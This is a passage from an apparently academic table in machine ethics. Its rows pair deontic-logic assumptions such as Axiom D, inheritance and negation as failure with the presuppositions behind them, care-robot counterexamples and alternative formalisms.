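| Axiom D | Nobody has contrary duties | O(d) and O(¬d), equally strong | Default logic on the credulous reading |
| Inheritance | Whoever ought to do two things together ought to do each of them | O(accept ∧ finish), with logs predicting that the robot won't finish | Sven Ove Hansson's ranking of actions |
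| Ranking by benefits | The act with the best results is right | A false entry that would help ten patients | Ranking by the agent's own compliance |
| One ranking for all agents | Preventing others' wrongs matters as much as avoiding one's own | A false entry that would prevent two by other robots | A separate ranking for each agent |
| Weights for every norm | All values are comparable | Two evenly matched options, then a minor norm that favours one | A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked |
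| No agent in the norm | The same circumstances give everyone the same duties | A fallen patient and two robots, one without a lifting arm | Duties indexed to agents |
| No label for whose norm it is | One code is correct for everyone | Contrary rules from two wards | A separate operator for each ward |
| A single fixed ranking | Contested questions have one answer | The record system offline and the committee divided | A set of rankings |
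| O(p) → ◇p | Nobody has a duty that they cannot fulfil | A flat battery at nine o'clock | SDL, which requires only that duties be consistent |
| Deontic detachment | Duties follow from what an ideal agent would do | A missed delivery, and the question whether to record the dose | Bonevac's logic, which gives the facts priority |
| Permission as the absence of a ban | Whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed | A lift that the code doesn't mention | Strong permission |
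| "not p" for missing facts | An agent may ignore a danger that nobody has recorded | A blank allergy record | Explicit negation |
| A condition on intentions | The same act can be right or wrong depending on its aim | Two planners that choose the same act for different goals | A check of actions and outcomes only |
| Rule R14 | Knowing one's duty is enough to intend to do it | A known duty in a robot with no desire to fulfil its duties | A rule that also requires the desire |
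| O(d) stored as a report | A duty exists because a code contains it | Norm 1 deleted from the written code but not from memory | O(d) stored as an order |
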